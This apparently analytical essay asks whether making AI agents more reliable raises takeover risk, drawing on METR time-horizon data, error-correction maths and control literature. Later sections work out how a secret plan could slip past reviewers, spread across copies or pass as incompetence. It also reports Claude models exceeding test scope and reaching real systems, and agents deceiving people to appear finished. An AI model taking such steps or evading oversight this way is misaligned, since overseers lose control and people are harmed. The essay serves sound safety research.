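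In the sense that the worry needs, premise 2 lacks support as a claim about reliability work in general. Teaching an agent to retry a failed request or double-check a refund gives it no evident reason to pursue anything beyond the job. The premise is more plausible for training on projects that run for weeks and pass from copy to copy, where success depends on every copy pursuing the same end. One long task of this kind is harder to distinguish from many separate ones, so the skill developers are trying to teach is close to coherence across tasks.

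## How error correction lengthens the tasks an agent can finish

Premise 1, that reliability work raises an agent's ability to finish long plans of any kind, rests mostly on arithmetic. Suppose an agent must move a company's customer records to a new system in 100 steps, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will finish the job only about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time.

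An agent that errs on a small share e of its steps has an even chance of completing about 0.693/e steps without a mistake (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 steps at 0.1%, though a user who watched the two agents take only a few steps could not tell them apart. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the job an agent can take on, even when the rate is already so low that the improvement looks trivial.

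*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared patterns of how success falls as tasks get longer, using 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a pattern in which each added step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. The other eight followed a threshold or a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. The kind of task mattered nearly as much as the model.

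### An agent's half-life

Most work doesn't divide into equal steps, so researchers measure the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. An agent's 50% time horizon, or T50, is the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, began publishing such horizons in March 2025. Using METR's data, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

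S(t) = 0.5^(t / T50)

and T50 works like the half-life of a radioactive element. Success halves with each added T50, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, and doubling the length of any task squares the chance of finishing it. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. With a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and the same for Tuesday's, it has a 25% chance of getting through both.

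The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same formula:

Tp = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. Horizons were doubling every seven months at the time, so Ord calculated that each extra nine would add about two years to the time needed to reach a given task length.

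Ord found that the model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, though it used one number per agent instead of two. The fit suggested that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents in early 2025 were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

### METR's horizons

METR's current formula allows for a gap between the 50% and 80% horizons that varies from agent to agent. METR gives each agent about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people have timed most of these, and researchers have estimated the rest. METR then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, from which the horizon at success rate p is

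p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and widens the gap between the two horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

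The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model on the 50% measure in March 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. Setting β at 0.57 reproduces those two figures, and the formulas then give the remaining figures.

| Success rate | Horizon with a constant hazard | Horizon from METR's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
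| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 14 seconds |

The last row is only an illustration. METR publishes no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. But the table shows that a long 50% horizon is a poor guide to the work an agent can do dependably.

The headline 50% horizon can even make a gain in reliability look like a loss of ability. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and those failures flatten the curve fitted to success rates across task lengths. As an experiment, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The estimated 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and no longer overstated success on long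 tasks.

Estimates for strong models are also very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few research-engineering tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks. The set had few tasks that long, and according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions.

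The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In the January analysis, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift a single model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doublings aren't all equally hard, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

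METR published new measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

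Horizons on ordinary work may be far shorter than METR's trend suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a projection of that trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. The projection gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. Naam converted the 26.7 hours from scores on a general index of AI ability, so the ratios are only rough. Still, a gap in this direction is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole of their work than when a program scores it.

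Human workers also succeed less often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing agents with the people who attempted the same tasks, whose fitted success rate on a 16-hour task was 22%. GPT-5 was more reliable than these people on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. Measured this way, the horizon of the best models doubled every 1.9 months instead of every 6.8. METR thinks its human testers had too little incentive to finish the long tasks, so the comparison probably overstates how well agents do relative to people. Still, if people carry out plans that take several months without having a 99% horizon that long, an agent doesn't need one to carry out similar plans.

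### Where the half-life model fails

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and k describes how the risk of failure changes during a task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for the human testers. If these estimates are right, agents do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the half-life model predicts, and worse on shorter ones. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right.

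*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the hazard can appear to fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A constant hazard fitted to the first figure would predict less than 4% for ten-hour tasks. The hazard therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each task, because few of the successes on long tasks come from the hard group. Ord had mentioned the problem in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao proves that the kind of curve METR uses is compatible even with a hazard that rises during each task.

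Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally difficult when the task around it grows. The model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic, multiplying each result by one given number and adding another. It attempted each of 100 chains eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48, of which the first 24 were identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A follow-up experiment showed that most of this drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With another model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 to 96 steps cut success on the first half by 31.5 percentage points. These are small models on an artificial task, and the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger agents. Still, the results mean that multiplying the success rates of short tasks can overestimate success on a long one.

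Repairing errors makes the biggest difference to the length of task an agent can finish. The multiplication at the start of this section is right only if a single mistake is fatal, and in most work it isn't. Programmers make mistakes all day and still deliver working programs. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step job 90% of the time instead of 37%. Reducing its error rate to 0.1% without any repair would lengthen the tasks it can finish by the same amount.

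This agent still has a half-life, but a longer one. An agent that could undo any mistake would have none, because a mistake would only slow it down, and it could finish a task of any length that its budget allowed. Current agents are somewhere in between. METR's researchers compared transcripts of failed runs for the 2025 paper and saw that newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. The newer models still struggled without clear feedback to show that something had gone wrong.

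### Voting

One way to reduce errors without improving the model is to ask it the same question several times and let the answers vote. Suppose each step has two possible answers, the model picks the right one 90% of the time, and a program keeps asking until one answer leads by k votes. The chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + 9^k)

The formula has a short proof. If we take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead, and turn every right vote into a wrong one and vice versa, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, and a right vote is nine times as likely as a wrong one, so each sequence that reaches the right answer is 9^k times as likely as the matching sequence that reaches the wrong one.

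| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong result on one step | Chance that a million steps are all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | practically none | 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | practically none | 3.7 |
| 6 | 1 in 531,442 | 15% | 7.5 |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million | 81% | 8.7 |
| 8 | 1 in 43 million | 98% | 10 |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote takes a little more than one additional question per step and makes errors about nine times rarer. A model that would probably fail within ten steps on its own can therefore complete a million by asking about ten questions per step instead of one.

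*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi without an error by voting on every move, with k set at 3. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks has 1,048,575 moves. If each vote had been 90% accurate, requiring a lead of three would have left more than 1,400 wrong moves, so the model's accuracy per vote must have been far higher. The number of undecided moves fell exponentially after the first three rounds of voting, though a few moves needed more than five rounds.

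This result depends on the errors being independent. Voting reduces random errors, but it reinforces systematic ones. If the model misunderstands one step and prefers the wrong answer 90% of the time, the same formula shows that waiting for a lead of eight votes makes the wrong answer virtually certain. One such step in a million is enough to make the whole task fail.

Agents often make the same mistakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often all of them will fail. METR's data show a similar pattern in repeated attempts at whole tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third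 and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Rerunning a task can therefore help only if the agent sometimes solves it.

Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. Checking whether two models chose the same disk is easy, but two working programs of 3,000 lines may have no lines in common.

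### Tiny steps

Splitting a job into small steps avoids that last difficulty. A program gives the model one piece of the job with only the information that piece requires, checks the result or puts it to a vote, records it, and starts the next piece with a fresh prompt. Errors are easier to locate because only one thing has changed since the last check. Short prompts also help if much of the added difficulty of a step in a long task comes from the amount of material the model has to keep track of, as it did in Zhao's experiments.

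The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A few lines of text describe the position, every step has the same form, and mathematicians have long known a rule that gives the next move. METR would hesitate to call this a long task. By its definition, solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits so easily. METR's example of a real long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has been tried. The puzzle's moves depend on each other, so they can't be divided among helpers working at the same time, but none of them requires knowing why an earlier attempt failed.

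The result is strong evidence that agents can carry out very long procedures almost without error once someone has written them down, but not that agents can write the procedures themselves. Dividing "move these records to the new system" into steps requires knowing which tables depend on which others, and voting on the existing steps won't reveal that one is missing.

Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents passed pieces of a task to other agents in a hierarchy. In some of these experiments, agents violated their permissions more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even though they completed more of their tasks.

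### Tests, retries and notes

An outside verifier is any check other than the model's own judgment that can reject a bad result, such as a compiler, a set of software tests, or a rule that the accounts must balance. Suppose an agent writes a correct function 80% of the time, and tests catch 95% of the incorrect ones and never reject a correct one. If the agent retries each function until it passes, only 1.2% of the passing functions are wrong, so the chance that a 20-function program has no errors rises from about 1% to 78%.

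The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent that has misread the specification may fail the same test every time. The mistakes that get through are also the ones the tests don't detect, and if an agent learns to aim at passing the tests instead of writing a correct function, more retries give it more chances to pass with incorrect code. It therefore helps to have a checker that doesn't make the same mistakes as the model.

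Timeouts and server errors have nothing to do with the agent's judgment. At the one-in-five fault rate of the Princeton tests, an agent that needed 50 tool calls would finish about once in 70,000 attempts if every fault ended the task. If it could try each call up to four times, and faults were independent, it would finish 92% of the time. Real faults tend to cluster, so a well-built agent waits longer after each failure before retrying.

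Retrying isn't always safe. A payment request that times out may have gone through, and an agent that sends it again may pay twice. The agent has to check whether the first request went through, or use a service that recognises repeated requests. Pan and colleagues list both endless retrying and asking a person for help too late as failures. Their remedies include rollback and firm rules for when the agent must stop. Rollback works for a database with a backup, but not for an email that someone has already read, and some plans allow no second attempt.

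Memory helps with a different problem, which is that a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. By the tenth hour of a job, an instruction from the first hour may no longer be in that text, or may be buried in it. Developers therefore have agents keep a file of what they have finished, what they decided and why, and which limits still apply, and read it when they resume work. A note such as "the customer database is live, change nothing" could have been useful in Lemkin's project, provided the agent obeyed it.

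Notes also make an agent's mistakes last longer. If the agent writes that a test passed when it didn't, every later session starts from the same false belief, and an error that might have disappeared on a rerun becomes permanent. Attackers can plant false entries too. Pan and colleagues recommend recording where each remembered item came from, what authority it carries and whether the agent can recover if the item proves wrong. Any agent that works for weeks will need ordinary bookkeeping of this kind.

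### Training on long tasks

The methods so far mostly improve the system around a model, but developers can also train the model itself by reinforcement learning. They have it attempt a long task many times and score each attempt, often with an automatic test of the final result. They then adjust the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt in which the model broke something and then fixed it earns the same score as one without mistakes, so this training can teach the model to fix its mistakes without anyone writing instructions for doing so.

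Long tasks make this slow. A single score at the end of a 2,000-step attempt doesn't show which steps contributed to it, and if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, developers have to run 999 failed attempts to get one good example. They can reduce both problems by starting with shorter tasks or by scoring intermediate results, but someone has to decide which intermediate results count as progress.

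There must also be a way to score the attempt. Newsroom America's account of the METR update notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a direction for research. A company could train an agent on thousands of software projects in a week, but finding out whether a five-year business plan was any good could take years.

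### Good plans and bad plans

The value of 0.999^100 is the same whatever the hundred steps are for. To that extent premise 1 is correct, and the gain can be large, since removing nine tenths of the remaining errors makes the longest feasible plan ten times as long.

But the premise covers plans "of any kind", and several of these methods improve only the job they were made for. A set of tests for payroll software helps an agent finish that software, but doesn't help it decide whether a security team has noticed an intruder. The million-step system needed a puzzle that could be divided into identical moves, and nobody has a way to divide taking control of a data centre like that. A model keeps what it learned in training when it starts a new project, but someone, or the agent itself, has to build new tests and procedures.

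An agent that could write its own procedures and checks for unfamiliar work would remove much of this limit. Agents already write tests for their own code, but as of November 2026 they still did poorly where success is harder to define. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which requires inventing a way to check a complicated ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

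## Whether unreliability is what holds a takeover back

Unreliability makes agents safe only if a takeover requires something they do unreliably. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith lists the conditions that must hold before an AI would seek power over people, and groups them into agency, motivation and incentives.

To meet the agency conditions, the AI has to be able to search for plans, compare them and carry one out, and its behavior has to come from such planning. (A language model might be able to plan without its output being the result of a plan.) Some of the plans it considers have to involve taking power. It also needs what Carlsmith calls adequate execution coherence, meaning it carries out the plan it chose instead of dropping it for other priorities.

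To be motivated to take over, an AI has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from breaking into more computers, but it wouldn't have time.

Finally, seeking power has to look better to the AI than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the AI to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants money she could only spend on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

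Reliability only partly affects execution coherence. An agent that sticks to its plan but mistypes a command has the coherence Carlsmith describes and still fails. Reliability has a larger effect on the chance of success, which can decide whether an attempt is worth making. Suppose an agent values successfully seizing power at +10, a failed attempt at −10 and its ordinary work at 0, and that seizing power takes 100 steps without a mistake. At an error rate of 1% per step, it has a 37% chance of success, so an attempt is worth 0.37 × 10 − 0.63 × 10 = −2.6 and the agent keeps working. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to 90% and an attempt is worth +8. More reliable execution could therefore make a well-behaved agent rebel without any change in what it wants.

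Carlsmith thinks existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions, and that developers are aiming for most of them because a good AI employee would need them. He is less sure about the incentives. The classic argument for expecting a takeover assumes an AI so powerful that it could succeed easily and by many routes. The risk of failure would hardly matter to such an AI, but it matters a great deal to a weaker one.

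### Arguments from inability

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it could not carry out a catastrophe even if it tried. It is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what the system wants. Arguing that the system wouldn't try requires evidence about its goals, and arguing that someone would stop it requires evidence about safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three arguments. It first claims, about misalignment, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It later claims that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

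In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

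"Limited capabilities" covers much more than unreliability, and METR's tests from earlier in the year give a better idea of what the models lacked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for these tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the models could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it robust enough to survive a determined effort to shut it down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do.

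Some of their mistakes look like ordinary unreliability. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a commentary on the findings, explains that a rogue agent would have to complete a long series of steps without one catastrophic mistake, then survive an investigation in which all the records had to be consistent. In tests of such behavior, agents gave incoherent justifications and disguised commands in ways that made them more conspicuous.

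Other mistakes were failures of judgment, which steadier execution wouldn't fix. METR's researcher inside Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and the best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. Claude Opus 4.7, given $5,000 and four days on the internet to make as much money as it could, made nothing in any of its four runs, which counts as perfect outcome consistency by the Princeton group's measure.

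To see how the two weaknesses combine, suppose a plan requires five strategic choices, each between a good option and a bad one, followed by 100 steps that must all go right.

| Share of strategic choices the agent gets right | Success if 1% of steps go wrong | Success if 0.1% of steps go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1% | 3% |
| 90% | 22% | 53% |

Cutting the error rate multiplies the chance of success by about two and a half in both rows. This adds only two percentage points for an agent that guesses at strategy, but more than 30 for one with good judgment. The number of choices is made up, and in practice it is hard to tell slips from poor judgment. Even so, unreliability was probably not the main obstacle for the models METR tested in early 2026, and it will matter more once agents are better strategists.

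Tests of later models found both problems again. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 hard software tasks and a more open-ended research task. The model occasionally misread subtle instructions, which reliability work might fix, and on the research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR concluded that the model was likely unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what it could do.

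Arguments that AI is safe because it lacks some ability generally have this difficulty. They stop holding once AI gains the ability, and it may not be obvious when that happens. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own case, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months of its spring report. According to 80,000 Hours, until 2026 one could confidently say that agents were too unreliable to go rogue with much success, but that argument no longer holds up well unless companies also take active countermeasures.

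### Three ways that risk rises with capability

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes three reasons to expect more danger from more capable AIs.

First, stronger models are more likely to be badly misaligned, to the point of strategically deceiving their developers, without anyone noticing. Greenblatt expects them to do more of their reasoning in forms that people can't read. He also expects more of their abilities to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

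Companies will also use stronger AIs more and give them wider permissions. People now restrict agents' access and check their work, especially where a mistake would be very serious. Greenblatt expects powerful AIs to run on their own at enormous scale, because that will be so productive.

Lastly, stronger AIs are better at gaining power. Greenblatt divides this into sabotaging a company's work while doing an assigned job, escaping the company's control, and taking over once free. An AI could be capable of escaping and still be far from capable of the other two.

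Greenblatt roughly estimates the risk at three levels of AI ability. For AIs that triple the speed of AI research, he considers the risk roughly as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises twentyfold, to 5%, for AIs that speed up the research tenfold, and reaches 25% for AIs just able to automate it completely. These figures assume that the company does nothing special about hidden misalignment but still takes whatever precautions are useful for other reasons. They are guesses, and Greenblatt calls them very uncertain.

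It is hard to say where current models stand on this scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed that question with extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

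Of Greenblatt's three reasons, the ability to gain power is the one that reliability most clearly affects, particularly when gaining power requires long, secret work. Reliability's effect on permissions may be just as important. If people supervise agents closely because mistakes do damage, they will supervise them less as mistakes become rare, even if the agents' goals are no better. Unreliability would then protect people by keeping them cautious, whether or not it would also make a secret takeover plan fail.

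This protection is already patchy, though. 80,000 Hours reports that most people who use agents at technology companies let them act without ever asking permission and do whatever the employee can. Lemkin's agent still had enough access to delete a live database after days of ignoring instructions. If people give this much access to agents that make such mistakes, making agents more reliable will change their permissions less than Greenblatt's reasoning implies.

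Reliability affects the likelihood of misalignment only through how developers achieve it. Training agents on long tasks makes them more reliable, but it is also the kind of training Greenblatt worries about.

### Plans that allow only one try

Most useful work allows for failure. If an agent's code doesn't run, the agent can try again, and its user may never hear about the first attempt. Someone planning a coup can't retry in this way. METR's findings suggest that being able to retry matters for current agents. 80,000 Hours describes these agents as far better when they can make many small attempts and quickly see whether each has worked.

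An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. That is its chance of carrying out a 100-step secret plan in which any mistake exposes it and rules out another try. Suppose the job is instead a 100-step piece of software that a test can check. A mistake still ruins the attempt, but the agent can start again up to four times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.63^5, or about 90%.

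| | Useful task, up to five tries | Secret plan, one try |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps go wrong | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% of steps go wrong | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Cutting errors tenfold raises the success rate by ten percentage points on the useful task and by 53 on the secret plan. A customer who looked only at finished software would see a slightly better agent and have little reason to suspect that a far more dangerous ability had improved so much. The example also suggests that agents can be commercially valuable well before they are reliable enough for a plan that allows no mistakes, and that reliability work shrinks this margin of safety.

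The result depends on reviewers catching every slip, which is a generous assumption. If they recognise only one slip in ten as suspicious, and the agent can quietly redo the step after the other nine, its risk of exposure falls to 0.1% per step. Even the clumsy agent then completes the secret plan 90% of the time. The missed slips help it as much as a tenfold cut in its errors would. Reviewers could plausibly miss that many in a workplace where agents often break things by accident.

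The example also assumes a single agent, but a company may run thousands of copies. If five copies try separately and nobody connects their failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is again about 90%. If the company shuts them all down as soon as it catches one, the chance that all five avoid mistakes is below 1%. Extra copies therefore make the plan more likely to succeed only if people fail to respond to the first one they catch. Reliability matters even more when catching one copy shuts down the rest, because five copies with the lower error rate would all stay hidden 61% of the time.

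Both figures are based on the assumption that the copies are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and may also cooperate. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on their tasks together.

A plan can also be spread over many small actions. An AI could weaken a company's computer security or its safety research a little at a time while doing the job it was given, as in the first part of Greenblatt's account of gaining power. Failing at half of its attempts would slow the plan down without stopping it, because a failed attempt would look like poor work.

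On the other hand, a gradual plan gives people more chances to notice it. If each harmful action has a 1% chance of drawing serious scrutiny, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will. David Rein, the METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic playing an evil Claude, thought the company's monitoring might well miss any particular action. But a model would have to take many actions to achieve anything significant, and Rein estimated that it would be caught within days or at most weeks. So patience helps an unreliable agent mainly where nobody reviews its work or where the harm is hard to tell from incompetence.

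### More capable and less coherent

Even if agents stay erratic, they may become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein, whose hot mess theory holds that smarter systems behave less coherently, conceded as much in the original essay. He described an entity's effective capability as roughly a product:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose an AI has a total capability of 100 and applies half of it coherently, so its effective capability is 50. Its successor has twice the total capability, but the coherent fraction falls by 30%, from 0.5 to 0.35. The successor's effective capability is 200 × 0.35 = 70, a gain of 40%. After five such generations, the coherent fraction would be below a tenth, but effective capability would be more than five times its starting value. As long as the fraction falls by less than half with each doubling of total capability, each successor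 will be better than the last at whatever it tries to do.

People are the obvious precedent. On Sohl-Dickstein's own account they are hopelessly inconsistent, and they nonetheless run the planet.

The product is less convincing for plans that allow no mistakes, because an agent can't make up for a fatal error by doing the next step brilliantly. But greater capability can still substitute for reliability if it lets the agent find a shorter plan. Suppose the agent that needed 100 steps and got 1% of them wrong has a more capable but less reliable successor, which needs only 50 steps but gets 1.4% of them wrong. The successor's chance of success is 0.986^50, or 49%, compared with 37% for the original agent.

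Sohl-Dickstein wanted researchers to settle the question by measuring effective capability directly. Hägele and colleagues found that long reasoning makes models' errors more erratic. Until researchers measure effective capability, that finding is a poor reason to expect unreliability to keep holding models back, because it concerns only the errors models still make.

### Clumsy misbehavior as a warning

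Unreliability might also protect people by revealing bad goals early. An AI that coherently pursued the wrong goal could seem cooperative until its aims and people's diverged. Sohl-Dickstein argues that if models are simply incoherent, this will be obvious at every stage of development. Developers would then learn about misalignment from failures that still do little harm, such as an agent trying to copy itself to an outside server but getting the address wrong.

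Frequent misbehavior is easy to find in testing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off and real internet access switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, testers are almost certain to see the behavior in 43 runs, but they would have only a 0.4% chance of seeing it if it occurred once in 10,000 runs.

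Current models are also bad at hiding evidence of their misbehavior. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the year's incidents were much easier to notice because they left a great deal of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning.

But someone has to check what an agent did to notice a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, until it found further transcripts in August. It then searched roughly 481 million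 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The January case makes a lack of known incidents less reassuring. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage and agreed with it. METR added that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That was true of its public use, but nobody knew then that an early version had already broken into someone's system.

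The incidents had an effect once they came to light. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders came to believe that AI development as a whole should slow down soon. This fits the early-warning argument, since the harm was small compared with a takeover and developers changed what they were doing.

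The earlier record is less encouraging. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents on a failure of operational security and on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both problems in documents published with earlier models, but this warning did not prevent the incidents.

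Companies also have reasons to prefer the more comfortable explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the hacking was best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later withdrew. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled this better. The configuration error was real, which made the explanation tempting, but it accounts only for how the models reached the internet, not for what they did there. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki case for many months without disclosing it. Moody also objects to calling any of these agents "rogue", arguing that the word makes for good headlines and obscures the real issues.

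These warnings also concern a milder kind of misalignment than a takeover would require, since the agents overstepped to complete their assigned tasks. METR found in the spring that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

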